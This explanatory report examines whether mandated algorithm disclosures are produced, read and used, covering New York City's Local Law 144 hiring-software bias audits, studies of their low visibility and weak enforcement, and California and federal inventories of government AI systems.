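# Do mandated public disclosures about algorithms get produced, read and used?

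## What disclosure mandates require and how their effect is measured

A disclosure mandate is a duty, under law or binding policy, to make specified information public. The United States Congress required accurate ingredient labels on food as early as 1906, and after the 1929 stock market crash it required companies that sold stock to the public to disclose their officers, earnings and liabilities. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) traces the idea from these laws to nutrition labels, school report cards and inventories of toxic pollution.

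Lawmakers now apply disclosure mandates to artificial intelligence and to older, simpler algorithms. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of the software that screens job applicants. American government agencies list their AI systems in public inventories, and the European Union collects the moderation decisions of online platforms in a database. Duties like these mostly leave organisations free to keep using whatever systems they like. Unlike a ban or a technical standard, a disclosure rule, as Fung and colleagues point out, leaves open whether the organisation should change anything, and relies on people's reactions to the published facts to push it. If nobody reacts, publication is the rule's only effect, and sometimes the required information is not published at all.

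### Where the information goes

Some mandates, such as New York's hiring rule, require a body to publish on its own website. The discloser picks the page, the file format and often how long the document stays up. Anyone who wants an overview has to visit every site. Other mandates require a filing in a central database. American listed companies send their reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which puts them all on one system, EDGAR, where readers can count and compare them. If the database's operator also lets users download the whole collection in machine-readable form (bulk access), a researcher can work on every filing at once.

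Under freedom of information laws, by contrast, a public body releases a record after somebody asks for it. Only five countries had national laws of this kind in 1980, and the Harvard policy scholar Archon Fung puts the number at ninety-three by 2012. Release on request guarantees at least one interested reader, the person who asked, but the record may reach nobody else.

Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, also distinguish disclosure policies by purpose. They use "targeted transparency" for rules that compel companies or agencies to disclose information in a standard format to achieve a specific goal, such as reducing road deaths or obesity. Calorie counts on menus are an example. Right-to-know and open-government policies are broader, and often aim only to make information available. An algorithm register can fit neither category well, because it has fixed fields,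 like a food label, but doesn't help readers make any particular decision.

### From duty to effect

Fung and colleagues describe an "action cycle" in which a mandate yields new information, users notice it and act on it, and disclosers notice and respond to what users did. Applying the cycle to algorithms requires a large assumption, that the information exists. A fuller account has six steps: someone must produce the document, it must be accurate, someone who could use it must find it, read it and use it, and conduct must change as a result.

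Production means that the document was published on time with its required fields filled in. Researchers test this with a field audit, in which they take a list of organisations, look for each one's document as a member of the public would, and record what they find. A study of New York's hiring rule used this method. A field audit misses documents that were posted where the searchers did not look, posted after they looked, or removed before they looked. A completeness check then compares each document with the list of required fields. This takes little effort, and a program can do it if the documents are in a database, but it does not detect false entries.

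Checking a disclosure's accuracy therefore requires a second source, such as an inspection, a test of the system or a court record, and that source may not exist. Hospitals in some American states must report medical errors, but Fung and colleagues note that few people are present when most errors happen and that even the doctor may not know that one occurred.

The usual evidence that people find and read disclosures is the server log, which records the pages a computer requested and when. Studies of EDGAR depend on such logs. The logs mix requests from automated programs with requests from people unless someone filters them, miss copies that circulate elsewhere, and don't show whether anyone read a page after opening it. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) cites a study of online contract terms by Yannis Bakos and two co-authors that shows how large the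 gap between opening and reading can be. About 1 person in 1,000 scrolled through the terms when the seller showed them before the agreement. The median time on the page was 29 seconds, enough to read fewer than 150 words of a text that averaged more than 2,000.

Interviews can show what a person was looking for and why they gave up, which logs do not record. Researchers have interviewed people about the Dutch algorithm register for this reason. The weakness of interviews is selection bias, because the people easiest to interview about a register are those who already know it exists.

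In the strict sense, a disclosure is used when someone relies on it for a traceable act: a study, news report, complaint, lawsuit, trade or policy change. Researchers trace use mainly through citations. Citation counts will understate use, because a journalist who finds a system in a register and then calls the agency may never mention the register, and a person who decides against applying for a job because of a disclosure leaves no record of why. Citation counts can also overstate use, since an article may cite a register only to note that it exists.

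The last link is the hardest to measure. American manufacturers reported lower releases of toxic chemicals after disclosure began, but Fung and colleagues note that some may have switched to unlisted and perhaps more toxic substances, while others changed only how they estimated their releases. It is also hard to show that disclosure caused a change. Sales of high-fat foods fell after nutrition labelling became compulsory, but Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that tastes may already have been shifting. Even a real change may not serve the law's purpose. Congress wanted nutrition labels to reduce heart disease. If a shopper uses them to choose biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the policy has effects but is not effective, in the terms Fung and colleagues use.

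Losses along the chain compound. In a hypothetical example, a law requires 1,000 bodies to publish one document each, and each link in the chain holds 80 percent of the time. Then 800 documents appear, and 640 of them are accurate. Potential users find 512 of those, read 410 and use 328, and 262 lead to a change in conduct. Only 26 percent of the required documents have that effect, even though each link usually holds. Now suppose that the rate for finding documents drops to 5 percent while the other rates stay at 80. About 16 documents then lead to a change in conduct, and perfecting every other link would raise that only to 50, so better forms and stricter audits would do very little unless the documents also became easier to find.

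This calculation is a simplification. The links are correlated in practice, since a researcher with bulk access finds all the documents at once, while one without it may find almost none. One successful lawsuit can also change how a whole industry behaves, regardless of what the average document achieves.

### The missing denominator

The invented example gave the number of bodies that the law required to disclose, which real evaluators often don't know. A county that grades restaurants can start from a list of restaurants, but there is no list of the organisations that use a certain kind of software, because the use happens inside each organisation.

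Legislators complicate the count by writing exemptions into the law. *Targeted Transparency in the Information Age*, a chapter of a book by Fung, Graham and Weil, calls the result "gerrymandered transparency". Its examples are nutrition labelling that exempted fast-food outlets and pollution reporting that exempted neighbourhood businesses releasing some of the most dangerous toxins. Outsiders can look up an exemption in the statute, but it is harder for them to see how a regulated body uses scope discretion, its freedom to decide for itself whether the duty applies to it. An employer may conclude that its software falls outside the rule because it only assists a human recruiter, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. If its website shows no audit, an outsider can't tell from the site whether the employer broke the law, interpreted it fairly or interpreted it in a way that suited it.

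The problem remains even when disclosers act in good faith. Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who focus more on what disclosers must say than on whether they must say it, cite the boards that approve consent forms for medical research. These boards are expert and have no motive to dodge the rules, yet they disagree enormously about what to tell subjects, even when given an identical research plan.

In another invented case, researchers check 1,000 employers and find 40 audits. If the law covered 50 of those employers, 80 percent complied, but if it covered 800, only 5 percent did. Researchers who don't know how many were covered can safely report only that they found 40 audits among 1,000 employers. That figure measures how visible the audits are, and they can infer little about compliance from it. A central database alone leaves the same gap, because it gives an exact count of the organizations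 that filed but not of those that should have. The gap closes only if bodies outside the rule must also file a negative declaration, which is a signed public statement that they have no system in scope.

### Two theories of disclosure

Fung, Graham and Weil argue that disclosure works when the information becomes "embedded" in the routines by which people already make decisions. For that to happen, the information must help users get something they want, arrive in a format and at a time and place that suit the choice, and be something they can understand. Los Angeles County's restaurant grades meet all three conditions. Since 1997, restaurants there have had to display an A, B or C in the window, based on an inspector's 100-point checklist, so diners see the grade when choosing where to eat. Revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C. Hygiene improved, and hospital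 admissions for food-related illness fell.

Disclosure of medical errors meets none of these conditions well. Doctors' disciplinary records have sometimes been scattered across county courthouses, and patients choose hospitals on their doctor's advice and within the limits of their insurance. For disclosure to work, the discloser must also notice what users do and have a reason to care. Fung and colleagues use the term "double embedding" because disclosure has to affect the decisions of both users and disclosers.

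This theory requires more than the word "transparency" might suggest. Fung, Graham and Weil studied eighteen disclosure policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007) and concluded that the information disclosed was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for. Labels on hazardous substances at work, for example, had little impact, partly because workers had little choice of employer and little power to change conditions. A job applicant who learns how an employer's screening software performs is in much the same position.

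The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think mandated disclosure is itself a flawed technique. They write that it "chronically fails to accomplish its purpose", which they take to be better decisions by the people who receive it. For it to succeed, lawmakers must choose the right facts, disclosers must interpret the rule and assemble the data, and readers must find, understand and weigh the result. They argue that this almost never happens. They also describe an "accumulation problem", in which lawmakers consider each disclosure alone but readers must divide their attention among all of them. Many people do not want to make the decisions anyway. In one study they cite, patients scored 80 out of 100 for wanting information and 33 for wanting to make their own medical decisions.

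They also describe harms from mandated disclosure: the fixed costs of compliance fall most heavily on small firms, educated readers gain more than poor ones, and a legislature that has passed a disclosure rule may consider the problem dealt with. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar 2014) concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". The earlier article was milder. It conceded that the Los Angeles grades seem to have worked, and denied that failure is inherent in every information regime.

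Richard Craswell, a Stanford law professor who agrees with about 85 percent of their case, objects that they never defend a criterion of success. Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, distinguishes static disclosures, which are meant to help people choose among existing products, from dynamic ones, which are meant to make sellers improve their products. Evidence that few consumers read a notice counts heavily against a static disclosure but less against a dynamic one, which only needs to result in enough pressure on the seller, whether from consumers or anyone else. The objection matters for algorithms because citizens can rarely choose another welfare agency, so most of what a public register could achieve would come from pressure on agencies to improve.

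### Disclosures that work without a mass readership

Pressure can come from intermediaries such as researchers, journalists, analysts, campaign groups and lawyers, who read disclosures on behalf of others. Environmental groups turned raw pollution reports into rankings of factories that residents could search by postcode. In *Disclosure*, Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014) favour designing disclosures for such readers from the start, with standard, machine-readable data.

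Ben-Shahar and Schneider anticipated this reply and doubted it, arguing that watchdog groups can get their information without a mandate and often rely on their own product tests. Their argument is fair for products such as toasters, but much weaker where outsiders cannot buy the product and try it, as with software inside a benefits office. Fung and colleagues also observe that private parties have no power to compel disclosure. Weil and colleagues acknowledge a different risk, that intermediaries' agendas may not match the interests of the people they claim to represent.

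Disclosure may also have a disciplining effect, meaning that having to write the disclosure changes the discloser's conduct, whether or not anyone reads it. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures became public, according to Fung and colleagues. Loewenstein and colleagues call this the "telltale heart effect", after the Poe story in which a murderer confesses because he imagines that the police can hear his victim's heart. They describe a study that compared the online menus of five fast-food chains in places with calorie-labelling laws and four chains in places without, from 2005 to 2011. The chains under the laws added more healthy main dishes, even though most research finds that diners barely respond to calorie counts. But healthy dishes remained a small part of the menu, and the average calorie content of main dishes changed no differently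 in the two groups.

Loewenstein and colleagues suspect that firms respond to disclosures even when the public isn't reading them because firms overestimate how closely they are being watched. They ask whether the effect will last once firms find out. Disclosure can also do harm. In experiments with advisers who had a conflict of interest, disclosing the conflict made some feel justified in giving more biased advice, and the people they advised ended up worse off than they would have been without disclosure.

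Server logs and citation counts cannot detect whether a disclosure mandate changes what the disclosing organisations do. Measuring that requires evidence of what those organisations changed and when, compared with similar organisations that were not required to publish.

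## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its Local Law 144 applies to software that employers use to screen job applicants and candidates for promotion. Each employer has wide discretion to decide whether the law covers its software. Employers publish the audits on their own websites, and the city keeps no public collection of them.

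The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and the mayor let it become law without signing it. An employer that uses an automated hiring tool must have it tested for bias and publish the results, but can keep using the tool whatever the results are. Fortune (2021) described a stricter rule, reporting that the bill would ban these tools unless a yearly audit could show that they wouldn't discriminate by race or gender.

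### What an employer must do

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) calls the software an "automated employment decision tool". The term covers software built on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or artificial intelligence that produces a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation. The software counts only if the employer uses that output to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in screening people. Spam filters, calculators and spreadsheets don't count. The law applies only if the job is linked to an office in the city and the person has applied for a specific position, so it doesn't cover software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply.

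Before using such a tool, the employer needs a bias audit no more than a year old. The auditor must be independent, which rules out anyone who helped build or distribute the tool or who has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The audit normally uses records of how the tool treated real applicants, at one employer or at several. If there are too few records, the auditor may use test data, and the published summary must explain why. The auditor may not guess an applicant's race or sex when the records omit it.

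The employer must then post a "clear and conspicuous" summary in the employment section of its website. The summary gives the date of the audit, the source of the data, the results for each group, the number of people whose group is unknown, and the date the employer began using the tool. It must stay up for at least six months after the employer last uses the tool.

Employers must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice lists the qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess, and the employer may put it on its careers page, in the job advertisement, or in a letter or email. The notice must also explain how to request a different selection process, if one is available. Under the city's rules, the employer doesn't have to provide one, so an applicant who objects to the software may have to withdraw.

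A first violation costs up to $500 and each later one between $500 and $1,500, and every day of unlawful use counts separately. A full year at the top rate would cost $547,500. Applicants get no new right to sue, though they keep their existing rights under discrimination law. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and began doing so on July 5, 2023, after two delays. (A different law, Local Law 35, has the city report each year on the algorithmic tools of its own agencies, as City & State (2026) notes.)

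### How the rules narrowed the law

The department's rules went through two drafts before the final version of April 2023, and much of the argument was about the words "substantially assist". In ordinary usage, the phrase could cover any score that a recruiter takes seriously. The final rules limit it to cases where the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment. The draft of September 2022 also covered outputs used to "modify" such conclusions, but the department dropped that word in December.

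Whether the law applies can depend on how an employer weights the software's score. Suppose one employer ranks applicants by a score that counts for 40 percent, an interview for 30 and experience for 30. The law applies because the score counts for more than either of the other criteria. A second employer buys the same software but weights the three criteria equally. Unless the score overrules the other two, this employer needs no audit and doesn't have to notify applicants.

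The final rules were broader than the drafts in one respect, because they covered more kinds of software. Both drafts covered only models whose makers refined them through cross-validation or with training and testing data, and the department removed that condition. The law still doesn't apply to any of this software if the employer gives its output little enough weight.

Lara Groves and colleagues studied the public comments on the rules and found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing the Audits* that Groves's team also linked the lobbying to the omission of disability, pregnancy and age from the audits.

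### The impact ratio

The central figure in every audit is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward, and divides it by the rate of the group with the highest rate. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the software advances 100 men and 70 women. The selection rates are 50 percent and 35 percent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. The ratio for men, who have the highest rate, is 1.00. Auditors do this calculation by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

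American regulators have long used a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, to interpret such numbers. If one group's selection rate is less than 80 percent of the highest group's rate (a ratio of 0.70, for example), federal agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disadvantages the group whether or not anyone intended it. But a ratio below 80 percent is only a reason to investigate further. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, doesn't treat the rule as the legal test for discrimination.

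Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio, such as four-fifths, that a tool must meet. The department's guidance confirms that the law requires no particular action after a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply. The city's rules include a sample audit of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", in which the ratio for Asian women is 0.33. An employer that posted those figures would have complied with Local Law 144.

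Impact ratios are unstable for small groups. In the city's other sample audit, the only ratio below 0.80 is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rules let an auditor leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, and these 17 women make up less than 1 percent of the sample. The summary must still show their number and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio, but a reader who didn't would see no ratio below 0.80.

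For tools that score people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss disparities among the top scorers. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25, but the audit would not show this. Gerchick and colleagues say one of the audits' main defects is that their metrics don't match how employers use the tools.

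### A search of 391 employers

Five months after enforcement began, very few audits were visible. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) provides the main evidence, from a field audit in which 155 students from a large lecture class at Cornell University searched for audits as job seekers would. After an hour of training, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, looking through its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. Between October 24 and November 9, 2023, each student first checked one employer, which a second student also checked, and then three more with less overlap between students.

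The researchers told the students to save anything that might be relevant, and later removed anything saved by mistake. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports then emailed the employers twice to ask whether the team had missed anything, and found two more audits that way.

The team found audit reports from 18 of the 391 employers (5 percent) and notices from 13 (3 percent). Only 11 employers had published both. At the time, 267 of the employers were advertising jobs in New York City, and they had published 14 of the audit reports and 12 of the notices.

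Even 5 percent is probably higher than a search of ordinary New York employers would give. The team's list consisted of organisations that had recently hired Cornell graduates, the country's top 100 internship providers, and employers whose audits the team had already found in a pilot. The team removed employers far from New York, which left 511, and drew its 391 at random from those. The pilot had found 14 employers with audits, and if all 14 stayed on the list, the draw would have included about 11 of them. However, the search could have undercounted notices, because the students never submitted an application and so could not see any that employers send only to applicants.

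An applicant would also have trouble finding these documents. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often ran out of time. Employers had put the documents in page footers, careers FAQs, drop-down menus and PDFs, among similar-looking privacy notices, diversity reports and pay audits. Only 31 percent of the records that students flagged as possible audits were audits, partly because students had been told to save everything.

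Finding an audit didn't help job seekers much either. Several employers relied on the same vendor's report, so the 18 audits amounted to 13 different documents, which were mostly tables with little explanation. Wright and colleagues judged that none of them explained enough for a job seeker to decide whether to opt out. The law doesn't even require a report to state that a lower ratio means a worse result for the group. One employer posted an audit under a long disclaimer, in which it argued that the law didn't cover its tool. Nobody has to publish the same figures for human recruiters, so an applicant who avoids the software can't know whether a person would treat them any better.

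### Why a missing audit isn't a violation

Wright and colleagues argue that these numbers do not show 95 percent non-compliance, and they list seven reasons why a searcher might find nothing. The employer may use no such tool, may use one without having heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool is out of scope. It may still be looking for an auditor, or it may be withholding a finished audit to limit its legal risk. It may send its notices by email or post, as the rules allow, or it may have put its documents somewhere hard to find.

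Some of these reasons are lawful and others are not, and a searcher can't tell which one applies. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation.

Of the 26 employers that answered Consumer Reports, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. That is a small and self-selected group, but their position is often reasonable under the rules as written. Wright and colleagues found no vendor offering a tool that completely replaces human discretion in hiring, so coverage nearly always depends on how much the software "assists". The department's definition excludes a company whose recruiters read every application and treat the score as one factor among several. Some employers also lack the data for an audit. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reports that many don't record applicants' race and gender.

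The employers' case is vulnerable because it depends on how recruiters behave, which outsiders can't see. If a tool ranks 1,000 applications and a recruiter opens only the top 50, the ranking is the only factor for the other 950 people, even though company policy may describe it as one of many. The rules cover sole reliance on an output. An employer could sincerely believe it was out of scope without having checked how its recruiters use the ranking.

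Some employers also appear to withhold bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, about 2 percent, were below 0.80. Yet people in the auditing industry told Groves and colleagues, in interviews for a companion study, that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also identified one employer that had taken its audit down before their search began. An archived copy showed ratios below 0.80 for two groups. They couldn't establish why the audit was removed, and the employer may simply have stopped using the tool in New York.

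A lawyer might well advise an employer not to post its audit results. A ratio of 0.70 does not violate Local Law 144, but posting it could help the EEOC or a rejected applicant build a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues argue that such a case could cost far more than the city's fines. Their evidence on cost is thin, since the first EEOC settlement over automated hiring, in 2023, was for $365,000, less than a year of fines at the maximum rate. The argument is stronger if it rests on the probability of being fined, because an employer that posts nothing has little reason to fear the fines unless the city is likely to find out.

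### The State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors called the enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published in 2024, and *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by the consultants Timko and Schmidt, describes the number over the audit period as "extremely low". The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's public helpline, with complaints about hiring software. Operators misrouted 75 percent of the calls, which never reached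 the department. One operator told the caller to complain to the employer.

Filing a complaint is also difficult because the department's guidance requires the name and type of the tool and an explanation of the suspected violation. An applicant who received no notice has the clearest grounds for complaint but may not know the tool's name or even that the employer used one. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers are complying.

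The department had also reviewed 32 companies with posted audits and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same material and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. These violations are unproven, and the figure counts problems rather than companies. Still, the department's reviewers missed a lot. According to DLA Piper, they had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

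All 32 companies had published something, so checking them could reveal flawed audits but not missing ones. The companies most exposed to scrutiny were therefore those that had tried to comply. Wright and colleagues say that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller found that the law permits proactive enforcement and that the department rarely tried it.

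In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources kept it reliant on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised clearer complaint instructions, better tracking, and interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so few, to set up a way to find violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the auditors listed. This weakens its claim about non-compliance, because a department that waits for complaints, and doesn't receive most of them, would see little evidence of non-compliance however common it was.

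The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given him more money and staff. *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (The Chief, October 2026) described an AI strategy built on enforcing existing laws. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, warns companies to expect more aggressive investigations and advises them to list their automated hiring tools now. These are signs of capacity and intent, but it is too early to count them as enforcement of Local Law 144.

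### Who used the posted audits

Nearly all the known readers of the audits are intermediaries, such as journalists and researchers. *NYC AI Audit Law*, by Fleischer-Black, describes an early search by journalists at the Cybersecurity Law Report, who found five companies' results with the help of tips from lawyers and auditors. Researchers have made the fullest use of the documents. Gerchick and colleagues, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities, gathered every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The collection contains 116 audits in 44 reports.

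Six people spent hundreds of hours collecting the audits. They searched careers pages, job descriptions, privacy policies and the websites of auditing firms, where one audit often led to several more. Many employers and auditors replaced each year's audit with the next at the same web address, so the team began saving permanent copies. It had to drop one report from its dataset because the report disappeared from the web before anyone had saved it properly. Most tables were not machine-readable, so the researchers extracted them with custom code or copied them by hand.

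Gerchick and colleagues' public dataset puts every result into one format, which let outsiders compare audits across tools, auditors, types of data and years for the first time. The team also used it to test how reliable the impact ratios were, and found that missing demographic data was a serious weakness. The tools could often be violating the four-fifths rule once the team accounted for applicants whose race or sex was unknown.

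The city's own sample audit, for example, reports a ratio of 0.84 for Black applicants and discloses that the calculation leaves out another 250 people of unknown sex or race. If 22 of those people were Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and the rate for white applicants stayed the same, the ratio would fall below 0.80.

Pooled data limits what anyone can conclude about a particular employer. Ten employers of equal size might share one tool and one audit. If nine of them advance half of the men and half of the women, and the tenth advances half of the men but only a quarter of the women, the tenth has a ratio of 0.50, but the ratio across all ten is 0.95. Each employer, including the tenth, may post the 0.95 figure, even if they were hiring for different kinds of jobs.

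The dataset also can't show how common biased tools are in New York. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, while an industry report put the share using applicant tracking software above 98 percent. Tracking software is a much wider category than the law covers, so an unknown part of that gap is lawful. If employers also withhold their worst results, the published ratios will make the tools look fairer than they are.

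In one case, government officials used the audits. The department took the 32 companies it reviewed from publications by Cornell and the ACLU, so the city was depending on outside researchers to find the documents that its own law required. The Comptroller's auditors then used the same list to show that the department had checked those companies badly. Disclosure did lead to official criticism, with the help of outside researchers, but it put more pressure on the regulator than on any employer.

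There is much weaker evidence that applicants, who were supposed to be the main users, use the audits. The people who searched for them in the Cornell study were students acting as applicants. A lawsuit is a more plausible use, and employers' lawyers worry about it, but the pooled data and missing groups in a posted audit would make it hard for a plaintiff to show what the tool did at one company.

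The law may have had more effect on employers who never posted anything. One company told Wright and colleagues that it uses automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service, in *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, found other employers avoiding the tools even without enforcement. This looks like a disciplining effect, and Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work this way, by making companies examine what their software does. It is less clear whether applicants are better off, because the recruiters who replace the software don't have to pass an audit either.

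## Inventories of AI used by American governments

An inventory is a public list of the algorithmic systems that a government uses, with a record for each. California, the federal government and New York City each ask their agencies every year which systems they use. A government can list all its own agencies, so these inventories show which ones answered. No one has comparable information about the hiring audits, since New York City has no list of the employers that screen applicants with software. The inventories are much less reliable about which systems exist, because each agency decides for itself which of its systems count.

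### California's first answer

In October 2023 California enacted Assembly Bill 302, which requires the state's Department of Technology to compile a "comprehensive inventory" of high-risk automated decision systems and report on it to the legislature every year until 2029. The law defines the software in almost the same terms as New York's hiring law, but adds that the software must materially affect people. A system is high-risk if it assists or replaces human decisions with "a legal or similarly significant effect". The law's examples are decisions about housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice. Agencies must also report systems they are still developing or buying.

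As written, California's duty is broader than New York's because it covers any assistance to a decision, while New York's covers only substantial assistance.

In 2024 the California Department of Technology emailed the definition of a high-risk system and a form to 204 state bodies, then sent weekly reminders. Its *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) records replies from 198 of them, or 97 percent. None of the 198 reported a high-risk system.

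CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the report and named two systems that seemed to qualify as high-risk. The corrections department scores most inmates on their risk of reoffending, using programs that include COMPAS, which earlier reporting had described as racially biased. The state's Employment Development Department had used Thomson Reuters software to score unemployment claims for fraud. It then paused benefits for 1.1 million people over the Christmas holidays in 2020, and a state analysis later found that about 600,000 of the claims were legitimate. Both departments had told the state that they used no high-risk system. The employment department refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used the software, saying the answer might help criminals.

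Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, said his department knew only what agencies reported. Even when an agency had a contract for software, the department didn't know whether or how the agency was using it. Asked whether the two systems qualified, Porat said it was up to agencies to interpret the law.

A named department's reply of "none" is close to a negative declaration, and these replies show that such a declaration can be wrong. But they also gave reporters a specific claim to contradict.

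### From none to six

The second report, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory*, came out in June 2026. The department surveyed 182 bodies, of which 175 replied and seven had an exemption or another reason not to. (The total fell mainly because California State University counted as one body instead of 24.) Four agencies reported eight systems, six of them in use:

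- The corrections department listed COMPAS, a second tool that predicts rearrest from a person's criminal record, and a system that recommends responses to parole violations.
- California State University listed Proctorio, which flags possible cheating in remote exams, and Turnitin's detector of AI-written essays.
- The Employment Development Department listed the Thomson Reuters fraud software.

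The other two were an image analyser for cannabis packaging, still in development, and an abandoned trial of a chatbot for reviewing job applications.

Most of this technology was old. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI*, a follow-up by CalMatters, notes that the corrections department had used COMPAS for at least a decade. The rise from zero to six therefore mostly reflects a change in what the state reported.

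The department attributed the change to more thorough questioning. In the second round, it asked whether a system's automated features were switched on, whether the system affected individual people and in what area of life, and whether staff acted on the output immediately or only after a wider review. It also met with the agencies to confirm their answers and let any agency that had left out a system file a supplementary response.

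This explanation is incomplete. The report describes the extra questions and meetings as a check on agencies that had already declared a high-risk system. Such a check can remove systems from the list, but it can't reveal that an agency wrongly reported having none. Something else probably led the corrections and employment departments to change their answers. The CalMatters article is an obvious candidate, since it had named both departments, but the state's report gives no reason. The employment department may also have read the law differently the second time, because unemployment insurance isn't one of the six areas in the statute and the department had to enter it as a separate category.

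The questioning led six agencies to withdraw seven systems (KPBS says six systems, but the transport department withdrew two). Most of these seem to have been reported in good faith when they didn't need to be. One was a cybersecurity product, and another had its automated features switched off. The Department of Rehabilitation's "Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling" is harder to judge from outside. The department said that the system only compiles data, and the law exempts such systems. The report gives each agency's reasons for withdrawing a system, so readers can see how the agency used its discretion over what to report. It gives no reasons for the agencies that answered "none" from the start.

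The records contain facts that an affected person could use. People with the highest score on the rearrest tool can't join certain community reentry programmes. The corrections department can't change an automated score, and anyone who disputes one must appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record. The employment department had earlier refused even to confirm that it used the fraud software. It now discloses that the software sorts claims into high, medium and low risk and uses the location of mobile devices. But the records don't give error rates for any of the six systems.

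The law also leaves out the University of California, the legislature, the courts and many boards. CalMatters notes that the law doesn't cover local governments or school districts either, although police forces and teachers use AI. CalMatters also listed Covered California, the state's health insurance marketplace, as exempt, but both state reports list it among the bodies surveyed. The state keeps a separate inventory of high-risk generative AI, but the technology department refused to give CalMatters a copy, saying its release would be an unnecessary security risk.

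### The federal inventories

Executive Order 13960 first required federal agencies to inventory their AI in 2020. Congress wrote the requirement into law in 2022 in the Advancing American AI Act, which requires an inventory every year through 2027. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, sets the details, and its guidance has no end date. Agencies list "use cases", meaning specific situations in which they design, develop, buy or use AI. They must include pilots and any use cases they retired in the past year. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and other agencies may leave out national security uses and most pure research.

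Early inventories were poor. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the 2022 inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. Three agencies reported no AI, and the other 20 reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that 15 of those 20 inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. Some didn't show whether a system was in use or still being planned, and two included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

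The 2025 inventory, which OMB published in consolidated form in April 2026, is much larger. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* counts 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 41 agencies, perhaps because some of the 56 had nothing to report. Agencies classed 445 of the uses as "high-impact", meaning the AI's output is the principal basis for a consequential decision or action. For these uses, agencies must also describe safeguards such as testing, impact assessment, monitoring and the appeal process.

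An agency can fail to report for years without deciding to hide anything. The Small Business Administration published its first inventory on March 12, 2026, six weeks after the deadline and more than five years after the executive order. According to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, officials believed from 2021 to 2023 that they had nothing to report, because they had asked only about uses inside the chief information officer's own office. At the time, the agency was using machine learning to detect fraud in pandemic loans. In 2024 the agency compiled an internal list of 21 uses and announced on its website that it would publish an inventory by December, but didn't. Officials couldn't tell GAO why, because the responsible staff had left and nobody had documented the decisions.

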